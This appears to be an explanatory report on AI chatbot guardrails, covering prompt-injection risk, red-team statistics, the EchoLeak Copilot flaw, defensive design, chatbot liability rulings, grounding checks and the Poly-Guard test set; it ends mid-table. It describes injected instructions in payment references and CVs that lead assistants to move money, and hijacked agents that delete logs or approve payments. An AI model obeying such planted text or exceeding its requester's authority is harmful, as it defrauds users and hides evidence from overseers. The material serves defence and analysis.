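A *confused deputy* is a program that an attacker tricks into using permissions the attacker lacks. The agency had already described such a case in August 2023, in David C's post *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*. A bank gives its customers an assistant that can answer questions about their finances and carry out instructions. An attacker sends a customer a transaction with a prompt injection in the reference. When the customer later asks whether they are spending more this month, the model reads the transactions, follows the planted instruction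 and sends the customer's money to the attacker.

The attacker never had access to the customer's account, but the assistant did. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check who it is acting for, so that it doesn't use the customer's permissions to carry out a stranger's request. This check is unreliable with a language model because the customer's question and the stranger's reference both influence what the model does next, and a payment request from the model doesn't show which of them prompted it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". A company can reduce how often the confusion happens and how much harm it does, but should expect some risk to remain.

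The December post gives an example of an indirect injection in which a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the CV for interview.

### What a 5 per cent miss rate means

Suppose a filter misses 5 per cent of injection attempts. If each attempt has the same chance of success and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64 per cent after 20 attempts and 95 per cent after 60. If the attacker uses one-penny payments, 60 attempts cost 60 pence. With a filter that misses 1 per cent, the chance is 45 per cent after 60 attempts and reaches 95 per cent after about 300.

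For ordinary abuse, which changes little from month to month, the same 5 per cent miss rate indicates how much of the harm gets through. If customers send the bank 1,000 abusive messages, the filter blocks about 950 and so prevents about 95 per cent of the harm. An attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails and may need only one success, so the miss rate then indicates how long the filter is likely to delay the attack. The same applies to a content filter when a user keeps trying to extract a forbidden answer from a chatbot.

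Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier with fixed settings gives the same text the same score every time. Sending a blocked message 60 times is no more effective than sending it once. If a fraudster sends identical references to 10,000 customers, the filter will block all of them or none.

Attacks also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of a bank's chatbots miss 9 per cent of attempts and the other half miss 1 per cent. The average is still 5 per cent, but an attacker who makes 60 attempts on a randomly chosen chatbot would have about a 72 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 95 per cent if every chatbot missed 5 per cent. The chance is lower because half the chatbots are hard targets.

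Test results show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on Anthropic's model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38 and 99 per cent. The test measured the model's resistance, not a separate filter's, but the results suggest that the simple formula, which assumes independence, works fairly well for a few attempts and exaggerates the danger of many.

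A miss rate can also understate the danger, because attackers learn. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes tests on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Testers from NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best succeeded 81 per cent of the time on tasks the testers had not used to develop it. A vendor's 5 per cent miss rate may likewise come from attacks that nobody had adapted to its filter.

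A large test set doesn't solve this problem. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a big collection of recorded attacks may be largely one attack repeated, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A filter that blocks 9,500 of 10,000 recorded attacks may have been tested against far fewer than 10,000 distinct attacks.

### Harmless words and harmful actions

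Prompt injections are often polite, although Amazon's content filter lists prompt attacks alongside hate and insults, which suggests they are a kind of unpleasant text. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), by the NCSC and its counterparts in four other countries, gives an example. Someone outside a company's IT team asks an agent to install a security patch on every device and to "please clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, although the person asking does not. The same request could be routine if it came from an administrator.

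The harm depends on what the agent can read and do. NIST tested five malicious tasks, which ranged from emailing a stranger an innocuous message to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. On average, the attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on one attempt and 80 per cent when the testers tried each attack 25 times. NIST warns that the average hides large differences between tasks. Stealing the files had a low success rate but would do great damage, while running a malicious script was likely to succeed and very damaging.

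In a hypothetical example, one attack on a bank works 90 per cent of the time and costs the bank £10 when it succeeds, while another works 1 per cent of the time and costs £100,000. The expected costs per attempt are £9 and £1,000. A filter that blocked every attack of the first kind and none of the second could have an excellent detection rate but save the bank very little.

Guardrail products can't easily report this difference, because neither Microsoft's true-or-false result nor Amazon's confidence rating depends on whether the chatbot behind the filter can move money. In the penny payment, the fraudster gets a link into the chatbot's answer, while in the NCSC's example the attacker empties the account. The payment reference could be equally easy to detect in both cases, but the second bank loses more because it let its assistant make payments. Its product managers and engineers probably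 made that decision before anyone configured a guardrail.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a person's work emails and documents, shows how much an assistant's access matters. Microsoft disclosed the flaw, which the security company Aim Security had named EchoLeak, in June 2025. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that an attacker could have extracted sensitive information from a user's connected Microsoft 365 services without the user clicking on anything. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cyber security institute's database, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical.

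Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said that nobody had used it in a real attack. The flaw's official title in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, is "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability". The title describes what an attacker could obtain, which helps a company assess its exposure more than a category of bad text would.

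Microsoft also lets customers limit the damage from similar flaws. According to *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability*, an analysis by the security vendor SOC Prime, a company can block Copilot from processing external emails or from reading emails that staff have labelled as sensitive. Blocking external emails removes a source of text from strangers, and blocking sensitive ones leaves less for an attacker to steal. Both controls make Copilot less useful. For example, Copilot can't summarise a customer's emailed complaint if it can't read external emails.

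Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, but its *CVE-2026-42824* describes a later flaw in the same product that also let an unauthorised attacker inject commands and obtain information. Microsoft has fixed that flaw too.

### Permissions, separation and logs

The NCSC recommends designing systems on the assumption that a model will sometimes follow the wrong instructions. David C wants developers to concentrate on ordinary software that limits what the system can do, whatever the model produces. He also endorses a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. For example, a model that reads emails from strangers should have no access to tools that a stranger couldn't use.

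A bank that followed this rule strictly would have trouble answering the question about monthly spending, because the model has to read references written by strangers, who have no right to see the customer's transactions. One solution is to divide the work between two models. *Beyond guardrails* (2026), from the software company Red Hat, describes a design in which a model without permissions reads the risky text and converts it into data of a few fixed types. A second model, which has permissions, receives only that data.

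At the bank, the first model could turn each payment into a category from a fixed list, such as rent or groceries. Ordinary software would add the date and amount from the bank's records. The second model would use these to answer the customer and would never receive the reference. A fraudster who confused the first model could still get a one-penny payment labelled as groceries, but couldn't pass on a link or an instruction to transfer money. However, Red Hat notes that developers have to build this design separately for each application, and that agents sometimes perform worse because the conversion removes context. The second model couldn't explain what a friend's payment was for, although the bank's app could display the reference without using a model.

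Red Hat also describes Tim Kellogg's rule of thumb that no agent should combine untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change something or send data out. The NCSC's imagined bank assistant has all three, since it reads references written by strangers, has access to the customer's account and can make payments. The bank could remove the third by letting the assistant prepare a payment but not send it. Ordinary software would show the customer the recipient and the amount, and send the money only after the customer confirmed. A customer who had only asked about spending would probably cancel an unexpected payment to a stranger.

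Logs matter because attackers usually have to experiment. David C suggests recording enough to notice suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input, output and tool use. Failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. In the calculation above, a filter that misses 5 per cent of attempts blocks an average of 19 before the first success. If somebody investigates the blocked attempts, the bank may be able to stop the attacker before one succeeds.

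A record of an agent's actions may not be enough to find the cause of an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and through it gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. Investigators would need to know what the agent had read beforehand. The guidance also recommends that agents have no write access to logs, so that a hijacked agent can't erase the evidence.

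These measures will still leave too much security risk for some systems, and David C concludes that such systems may not be a good use for a language model. For a bank, that could mean not offering a chatbot that makes payments, however good its guardrail is.

### What filters still contribute

International guidance that the NCSC helped write recommends filters as one of several input controls that can "partially mitigate" common risks. David C objects mainly to lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and to vendors that promise complete protection.

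Red Hat compares guardrails to web application firewalls, which scan requests to a website and block those that resemble known attacks. These firewalls are useful for old software that nobody can repair properly, but Red Hat calls them "at best a safety net". A filter usually runs on a smaller, less capable model than the one it protects, because a filter as powerful as the main model would make every request slower and more expensive.

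The comparison with firewalls makes guardrails look better than they are in one respect. A website's owner can usually fix the underlying flaw with parameterised queries, after which the firewall hardly matters. A chatbot's owner has no equivalent fix and so needs the filter permanently. This is a reason to have a filter, but also a reason not to rely on it to protect something as valuable as a customer's savings.

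Filters still make attacks harder, especially when a company acts on what they detect. Suppose the bank suspends any account after three blocked references. With a 5 per cent miss rate and independent attempts, the chance of getting through before the suspension is about 14 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the fraudster would need about 20 accounts, which are much harder to obtain than 60 pence. Some attackers would look for an easier target, and others would practise elsewhere first. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a contest with more than 250,000 attempts, in which participants successfully attacked each of 13 leading models at least once. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones too.

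The measured benefit of safeguards varies widely. VentureBeat reported tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in which the model operated a computer through its screen. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards, so the setting made more difference than the safeguards did.

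Results for a later model are much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes 129 test scenarios in which Claude Opus 5 controlled a web browser. Attacks succeeded 3.7 per cent of the time against the model alone. None succeeded after two layers were added, one to scan incoming text and one to block dangerous actions. This is the best evidence for filters so far, although the second layer limits what the agent can do, as the NCSC recommends. A true success rate of about 2 per cent could also produce zero successes in 129 trials, and an attacker can make far more attempts than that.

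Models themselves are also getting better at resisting prompt injection. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) cites a benchmark in which attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier, a security expert, agrees with the NCSC that prompt injection cannot be prevented in general, but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) says that reported incidents are still few, although prompt injection remained first in the 2026 list of risks from the security group OWASP.

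The NCSC's argument concerns current model designs, and a different design might weaken it. Red Hat describes an experimental method called ASIDE, which applies a fixed rotation to the list of numbers representing each token that the application has labelled as data. The rotation marks the token as data, and an attacker can't remove that mark by choosing different words. But the model still has to learn from training what the mark means, so ASIDE doesn't offer the guarantee of a parameterised query.

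For now, filters are probably most useful where it is least practical to keep untrusted text away from the model. A bank can replace the text of payment references with categories, but an assistant that drafts replies to complaints has to read whatever customers write. The bank can deny the assistant access to accounts and have staff approve each reply, but a filter is one of the few checks it can apply before the complaint reaches the model.

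## Air Canada's chatbot: factual errors and who answers for them

In November 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a bereaved customer the wrong refund rules, and the airline later had to pay compensation. A filter for abuse or planted instructions would have let the answer through, because it was polite and nobody had attacked the chatbot.

### The bereavement fare

The facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket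 was issued". The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept requests after travel was complete.

Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for 794.98 Canadian dollars and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the difference on 17 November. In February 2023, after many emails, another employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link.

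Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff but never gave the tribunal the relevant text.

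Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. For that, the airline had to owe Moffatt a duty of care and negligently make a misleading statement, and Moffatt had to reasonably rely on the statement and suffer a loss as a result. Rivers found negligence on little evidence, namely that the chatbot contradicted the web page and the airline couldn't explain why customers should trust one part of its site more than another or check one against the other.

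Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so the decision is a poor guide to how much checking would have counted as reasonable care. A language model may not have written the answer. The conversation took place before ChatGPT was released at the end of that month, and the reply could have been stock text written by someone at the airline.

The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The fares and taxes listed in the decision give damages of $670.88, but the tribunal's calculation contains two $10 errors, both in the airline's favour.

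### Later rulings on false chatbot statements

A German court has since gone further than the tribunal. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment company whose managing directors are doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 somebody asked the company's chatbot whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes and offered an appointment. Neither man had the specialist training, and the chatbot also gave them two other specialist titles that don't exist.

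Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that an outside contractor had trained it only on the company's own web texts, which contained no false claim about the directors. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected these arguments. After the complaint, Aesthetify had instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally about specialist titles and had added a keyword filter to suppress *Facharzt*, the German word for a medical specialist. The court treated the success of these changes as proof that the company controlled the chatbot. It added that Aesthetify should have taken such steps before launch, since patients were likely to ask about qualifications.

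The court prohibited Aesthetify from repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It did not decide whether a company would also be liable for a false answer that a user had provoked with leading questions. The law firm CMS's case summary, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), lists the judgment as not final in June 2026, with permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

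LG München I (2026), a Munich regional court judgment from the same month, concerns false statements about a company other than the AI's operator. Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear with search results. When a user searched for a publishing house with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, the summary began with "yes" and described dubious business practices by the publisher. It had confused the publisher with other companies, although none of the pages it linked to connected them.

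Google argued that it only displayed other people's information and that users knew to check the links. The court decided that the summary was Google's own statement, and that users' ability to check a false statement doesn't excuse whoever made it. It also found that Google could have compared the summary with its source pages, which is roughly what a grounding check does. The court granted most of the injunction the publisher wanted. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcomed the ruling and quoted its description of the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

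A year earlier, OpenAI had won a defamation case in the US state of Georgia. ChatGPT had given a journalist an invented accusation against Mark Walters, a radio host. *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) lists three independent reasons for the result: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he hadn't established any recoverable damages. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings about hallucinations, and comments that such lawsuits are pointless if those warnings are enough to prevent liability.

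The Hangzhou Internet Court in China also ruled for a developer, dismissing a user's claim around the beginning of 2026. A chatbot had invented a campus of a real university and told the user he would receive 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* reports that he sued for 9,999 yuan, partly on the basis of that promise. According to Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, the court classified the chatbot's output as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove both fault and actual harm. Neither side appealed, and Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, describes the judgment as final.

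These outcomes differ partly because the claimants sought different remedies. In Germany they sought an order to stop the false statements, which doesn't depend on fault. Walters and the user in Hangzhou sought money and had to prove fault. Moffatt also sought money and had to prove negligence, but had an advantage over both because the airline had told a customer something false about its own fares, the customer had spent money as a result, and the loss was easy to calculate.

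The courts disagree more directly about warnings. In Georgia, the court counted the reader's reasons for doubt in OpenAI's favor. The court in Hamm found no evidence that consumers generally distrust chatbots. It thought many of them trusted a computer's answer more than a person's, and said a company that expected distrust would hardly have put a chatbot on its website. The Munich court similarly reasoned that Google's summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. The rulings may be compatible, because a journalist testing a claim and a patient choosing a surgeon are different readers. But a company that relies on a small "AI can make mistakes" notice takes a considerable risk, at least in Germany.

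*The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, compares the Hamm and Air Canada cases and suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability for what chatbots say on companies' own websites. The Air Canada tribunal's stated reasoning did not go that far, since the tribunal applied a test of reasonable care. But the result was close to strict liability in practice, because the tribunal inferred a lack of care mostly from the contradiction.

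DLA Piper had found no similar decision in the United States by June 2026. Some companies pay without a ruling, such as the Canadian dealership in Edelstein's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, which honoured its chatbot's mistaken offer for a used car. The dealership paid after press coverage, so the case is evidence of reputational pressure more than of legal liability.

### How a grounding check scores an answer

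Companies can buy software that compares an answer with its sources, as the Munich court suggested. Amazon's version, the contextual grounding check, requires a grounding source of up to 100,000 characters, a query of up to 1,000, and a response of up to 5,000. It scores how well the response is grounded in the source and how relevant it is to the query. Any new information in the response lowers the grounding score. If either score is below the company's minimum, the guardrail can block the response or just report the score.

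In one of Amazon's examples, a bank's source text lists a 23.99 per cent charge for late credit-card payments. A customer asks about the transaction charge on a credit card, and the model answers 23.99 per cent. The answer is relevant but not grounded, because the source gives that figure only for late payments. A simple search of the source for "23.99" would not have caught the error. If the customer had asked about a current account and the model had correctly stated the late-payment charge, the answer would have been grounded but irrelevant.

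An answer can pass the relevance check even if most of it is irrelevant, because the software examines the answer in pieces and counts the whole as relevant if any one piece is. If the chatbot displays its answer while the model is still writing it, the customer may read an irrelevant answer before the software flags it.

A passing score means that a statistical model rated the answer as similar to what the source supports. The source itself may still be wrong, as with the bank's outdated price list, or incomplete. An airline's full rules may be longer than 100,000 characters, in which case other software has to choose which passages to supply. If it chooses the rules for medical refunds, the check will compare an answer about bereavement fares with those rules.

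A grounding check would probably have flagged the claim that Aesthetify's directors were specialists, because the company's web texts never described them that way. But the site did mention the specialist titles of other current and former doctors there, so the check would have had to match each title to the right doctor. The keyword filter that Aesthetify installed suppresses the word altogether. This prevents the illegal claim more dependably, but the chatbot can no longer tell patients which doctors are specialists.

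### How Automated Reasoning checks turn a policy into logic

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks try to replace a similarity score with a proof. A company uploads a document such as a staff handbook. As AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes, software breaks it into single statements and creates *variables*, which stand for facts that may differ from case to case, and *rules*, which connect them. A rule on parental leave might look like this:

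`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

The arrow means "if … then", so the rule is that an employee who works full-time and has been there for more than 12 months is eligible. The company also receives a report with two scores, one for how much of the document the rules cover and one for how faithfully they represent it. The report links each rule to the sentences it came from, so a personnel manager can check the rule without knowing formal logic.

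The check on a chatbot's answer has two stages. First, several language models independently translate the question and answer into the policy's variables. "I'm full-time and I've been here for 18 months" becomes the premises `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and "Yes, you are eligible" becomes the claim `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`. The share of models that agree on a translation is its confidence score. If three out of four agree, the confidence is 0.75, which would pass a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.9.

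In the second stage, a program called an SMT solver determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Call the rules *R*, the premises *P* and the claim *C*. The solver can test the claim by adding it to *R* and *P*, and then by adding its opposite. There are four main results:

| Result | What the solver has found | What Amazon advises |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | *R* and *P* cannot be true if *C* is false | Send the answer and keep the proof |
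| Invalid | *R* and *P* cannot be true if *C* is true | Rewrite or block the answer |
| Satisfiable | *C* could be true or false | Add the missing conditions, ask the customer or include a caveat |
| Impossible | *R* and *P* contradict each other | Look for a contradiction in the customer's statements, then in the rules |

For the employee with 18 months' service, the rule makes eligibility certain, so the result is Valid. If the chatbot tells an employee with six months' service that she isn't eligible, the answer may well be correct, but the result is only Satisfiable because the rule specifies who is eligible without excluding anyone else. For that answer to be Valid, somebody has to add a second rule that excludes everyone else.

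The solver's reasoning is mathematically sound, so mistakes come from its input. The translation may be wrong even if all the models agree, since models trained on similar text can misread a sentence in the same way. AWS considers the written description of each variable the most important factor in translation accuracy. If the description of `tenureMonths` doesn't mention that customers may state tenure in years, the models may fail to convert "two years" into 24 months.

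Ambiguous translations are common enough that Amazon built a tool for them. The tool, described in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), automatically rewrites unclear descriptions. A second tool works out how to change a policy so that it passes tests the company has written. If a test misstates the refund rules, this tool could presumably add the mistake to the policy.

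### The Air Canada answer under two fare policies

Suppose Air Canada had used both checks and supplied the correct policy, which excluded requests made after travel was complete. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply, which contradicts the policy. Its answer should therefore get a low grounding score and a high relevance score, and a sensible threshold would block it. The answer might still pass, because the grounding score covers the whole answer, which began with a true sentence saying that reduced fares existed.

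For the Automated Reasoning check, the policy might become this rule:

`(=> travelCompleted (not eligibleForBereavementFare))`

A good translation of the chatbot's answer would have the premise `travelCompleted = true` and the claim `eligibleForBereavementFare = true`. The rule makes the claim impossible, so the result is Invalid. The airline's software could then return the rule to the model and ask for a corrected answer. AWS's *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks* demonstrates this with an invented airline whose chatbot tells a passenger that she can correct a misspelled name at the airport. The check marks the answer Invalid because the policy requires an email.

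Air Canada's answer is harder to translate than Amazon's example because it only implied that the customer was eligible, by inviting people who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" to send in a form. The models would have to recognise this invitation as a claim about eligibility. If they missed the words about past travel, the premise would be absent and the result would be Satisfiable, a much weaker warning.

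The word "completed" is also ambiguous in Moffatt's case. Moffatt applied on 17 November, after the flight to Toronto but a day before the flight home, and the two flights were on separate tickets. Whether travel was "completed" depends on whether the policy treats them as one journey. Somebody who knows the airline's fares has to write the answer into the description of the variable, because a solver can't work it out.

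Now suppose instead that the airline had once accepted claims within 90 days and had forgotten to replace the old document. This is hypothetical, and nothing in the tribunal's decision suggests that it happened. The chatbot's answer would match the old policy almost word for word, so it would get a high grounding score and reach the customer. The logical rule would be:

`(=> (and deathInFamily (<= daysSinceTicketIssued 90)) eligibleForBereavementFare)`

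If the premises were a death in the family and a ticket less than 90 days old, the result would be Valid. Amazon advises companies to keep the supporting rules from such a result as "mathematically verifiable proof of validity". The airline's proof would follow correctly from the old policy document, but the answer would still be wrong. An investigator could later trace the mistake to that document, because the record identifies the rule and the version of the policy.

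A company can easily end up in this position. AWS lets customers edit a draft policy without affecting the numbered version that a live guardrail uses. This protects the chatbot from half-finished changes, but a new fare rule has no effect until somebody saves a new version and connects it to the guardrail.

The two checks would behave differently if the airline supplied both policies. The grounding check evaluates all sources together, so the old text might be enough to support the false answer. In the Automated Reasoning check, the two rules would conflict for anyone who had finished travelling and held a recent ticket. The check would return Impossible, alerting the airline that its documents contradicted each other. Air Canada's site did contain two incompatible answers, so this contradiction may be the most useful thing the check could have found.

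Some questions fall outside the rules. A customer might ask about a step-grandmother's funeral when the policy has no variable for family relationships. If the chatbot answers that step-grandparents count and that the customer should apply before travelling, the check might find the second part Valid and report the first as untranslated. Amazon ranks the main results by severity to produce an overall verdict, but untranslated text isn't in that ranking. Software that acts only on the overall verdict could therefore send the customer a partly checked answer.

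### What 99 per cent accuracy could mean

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the company's own figure of up to 99 per cent accuracy for these checks. An airline would need to know what that figure measures.

A check's accuracy does not show how many wrong answers it lets through. Suppose an airline's chatbot gives 10,000 answers about fares, of which 300 are wrong. A check that approved every answer would be 97 per cent accurate and catch no errors. A check with 99 per cent accuracy makes 100 mistakes. If they are all wrong answers that it approves, it misses a third of the errors and leaves the airline with 100 possible claims like Moffatt's. Another check with the same accuracy could catch every error but reject 100 correct answers, so that 100 customers have to telephone instead.

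Marketing pages also describe the figure as accuracy in "identifying correct model responses", which might instead mean that 99 per cent of the answers marked Valid are correct. That measure would give little indication of how many correct answers received another result. In either case, the figure could only apply to a particular set of policies and questions, since a parental-leave rule with two conditions is much easier to translate than an airline's tariff.

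An airline could get a more useful number by taking a few hundred real questions, having fare specialists mark the chatbot's answers against current policy, and recording what the check did with each answer. The specialists would need a reference besides the document supplied to the check, or they would repeat any mistake in it.

### Responsibility between the supplier, the operator and the customer

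Amazon leaves most of the decisions that mattered in the Air Canada case to the company using its product. According to Amazon's documentation, that company chooses the source text, reviews the rules, describes the variables and sets the thresholds. The company's own software must also act on Automated Reasoning findings, so if it ignores an Invalid result, the wrong answer still reaches the user.

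Some of this responsibility is easy to overlook. If an administrator updates a guardrail without specifying the grounding check's tier again, the tier resets to basic, which may score the same answer differently. AWS advises customers to test their thresholds on their own data before changing tiers, but an administrator who doesn't notice the reset has no reason to run that test.

Amazon's documentation places responsibility on the operator by dividing the work between a supplier and its customer. Rivers, for the tribunal, also held the operator responsible, but by asking what Air Canada owed Moffatt, who would not have been a party to any agreement between the airline and a software company. Such an agreement might let an airline recover the $812.02 from its supplier, but it wouldn't remove the passenger's claim against the airline. The Hamm court reasoned the same way about Aesthetify's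 contractor, because German competition law made the company answerable for the people it had hired to build the chatbot.

A supplier's role can still affect how a court divides the blame. California's AB 316, passed in 2025, prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. DLA Piper points out that they may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. An airline in California could therefore argue that a supplier's faulty check contributed to the error, but not that the chatbot acted autonomously.

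Whether buying a guardrail helps the operator in court depends on the claim. If the claim requires fault, a tested grounding check is evidence of care, and the Georgia court gave weight to industry-standard practices when it considered whether OpenAI had been negligent. Air Canada offered no such evidence. In Hamm, the filter hurt Aesthetify's case because it showed that the company could control what its chatbot said. Having no filter wouldn't have been safer, since the court also thought the company should have had one from the start.

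Logs can likewise help or hurt an airline. They can show that it checked its answers carefully, or that its software had marked the bereavement answer as Invalid for six months and nobody had looked. Security staff are unlikely to notice such a pattern because it involves no attacker and no forbidden words. The people who write the fare rules are most likely to recognise the error, but they can correct it only if somebody sends them the findings.

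## The Poly-Guard dataset: harm categories against written rules

Most guardrail filters sort text into harm categories such as hate, privacy or misconduct. Some of these names sound like legal terms, but each supplier chooses its own categories and defines them to suit its customers and training data. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot follows written rules therefore needs a different kind of test. Poly-Guard, a set of more than 100,000 test cases from June 2025, is one attempt to provide it. (PolyGuard, without the hyphen, is a separate moderation model.)

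### How NVIDIA chose its categories

The chipmaker NVIDIA has explained in unusual detail how it chose its harm categories. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) present 34,248 labelled prompts and exchanges for training guardrails. They started from the categories that OpenAI, Google, Meta and the industry group MLCommons already used, and kept those that overlapped, partly to make results easier to compare. They ended up with 12 core categories, including violence, profanity and privacy.

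Other decisions reflected the company's preferences. The team separated harassment from hate "to align with our organizational values" and because some customers might want to moderate them separately. It grouped confessions of crime with criminal planning, hoping that detecting a confession might help prevent violence. When annotators found harmful text that fitted no category, they described the harm in their own words. The team then turned these descriptions into nine more categories, including fraud, malware and unauthorised advice.

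Annotators could also mark an unclear text as "Needs Caution". Ghosh and colleagues counted these texts as safe in their own experiments, but a company could count them as unsafe to train a stricter filter. The team expects a gaming assistant to tolerate more dark humour than a product for business users. The annotators all lived in the United States and agreed with each other about 74 per cent of the time. The team does not claim that its list covers every risk.

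The privacy category shows how far such a definition can be from a legal test. It covers text that mentions a name, address or phone number, and personal information that "isn't publicly available". It also forbids anything that violates the privacy laws of the European Union, California or China. One yes-or-no category can't apply both the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects personal data even if it is public, and California's consumer privacy law, which largely excludes public information.

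The wording of the definition may not matter much. Ghosh and colleagues trained some versions of their model with full definitions and others with only the category names, and the definitions did not consistently improve the results. They suspect that the underlying model could already recognise each hazard from its topic. A "privacy" filter may therefore depend more on what its underlying model had already learned about privacy than on the definition its supplier publishes.

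### From written policies to test cases

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, criticise suppliers' categories as ad hoc and start from written policies instead. They collected more than 150 policies in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. Few of these are laws. The social media rules come from platforms such as Instagram and Reddit, the human resources rules from the codes of conduct of employers such as Google and IBM, and the finance rules from reports by bodies such as the OECD and the US Treasury. The general regulation rules do come from laws, namely the GDPR and the EU AI Act.

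A software agent found the policies online and worked through their tables of contents. A language model, usually GPT-4o, listed every prohibited action as a separate rule. It then split compound rules, merged duplicates and grouped the results into categories. This produced more than 1,000 rules in over 400 categories.

Next, models with few safety restrictions wrote examples that broke each rule. A model was then prompted to make each example harmless with as few changes as possible, for instance by turning it into a warning. The two versions are hard for a guardrail to tell apart because both contain the same alarming words. In finance, a model wrote five malicious and five acceptable requests for each of 706 rules, then reworded the malicious ones to sound beneficial to society.

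For part of the EU AI Act material, the team instead collected more than 20,000 paths through an online questionnaire that helps companies work out how the Act applies to their AI systems. About a fifth of the paths ended with the system classified as prohibited. A model turned these answers into requests, such as one from a technology executive who wants help with software that scores citizens' trustworthiness. Some of the GDPR examples come from real court cases.

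Language models wrote both the rules and the examples, so a guardrail's score partly measures whether it interprets the policies as those models did. The test cases are also unevenly distributed. Six social media and streaming platforms account for 84,412 of them, well over half.

### Scores by domain and category

Kang and colleagues tested 19 guardrails, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, with their default settings. They report recall (R), the detection rate, and F1, which combines recall with precision (P), the share of flagged cases that broke a rule. F1 is calculated as 2PR/(P + R). Half of the cases break a rule, so flagging everything would give a recall of 100 per cent, a precision of 50 per cent and an F1 of about 67, while flagging cases by coin toss would give an F1 of about 50.

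| Domain | Best F1 | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
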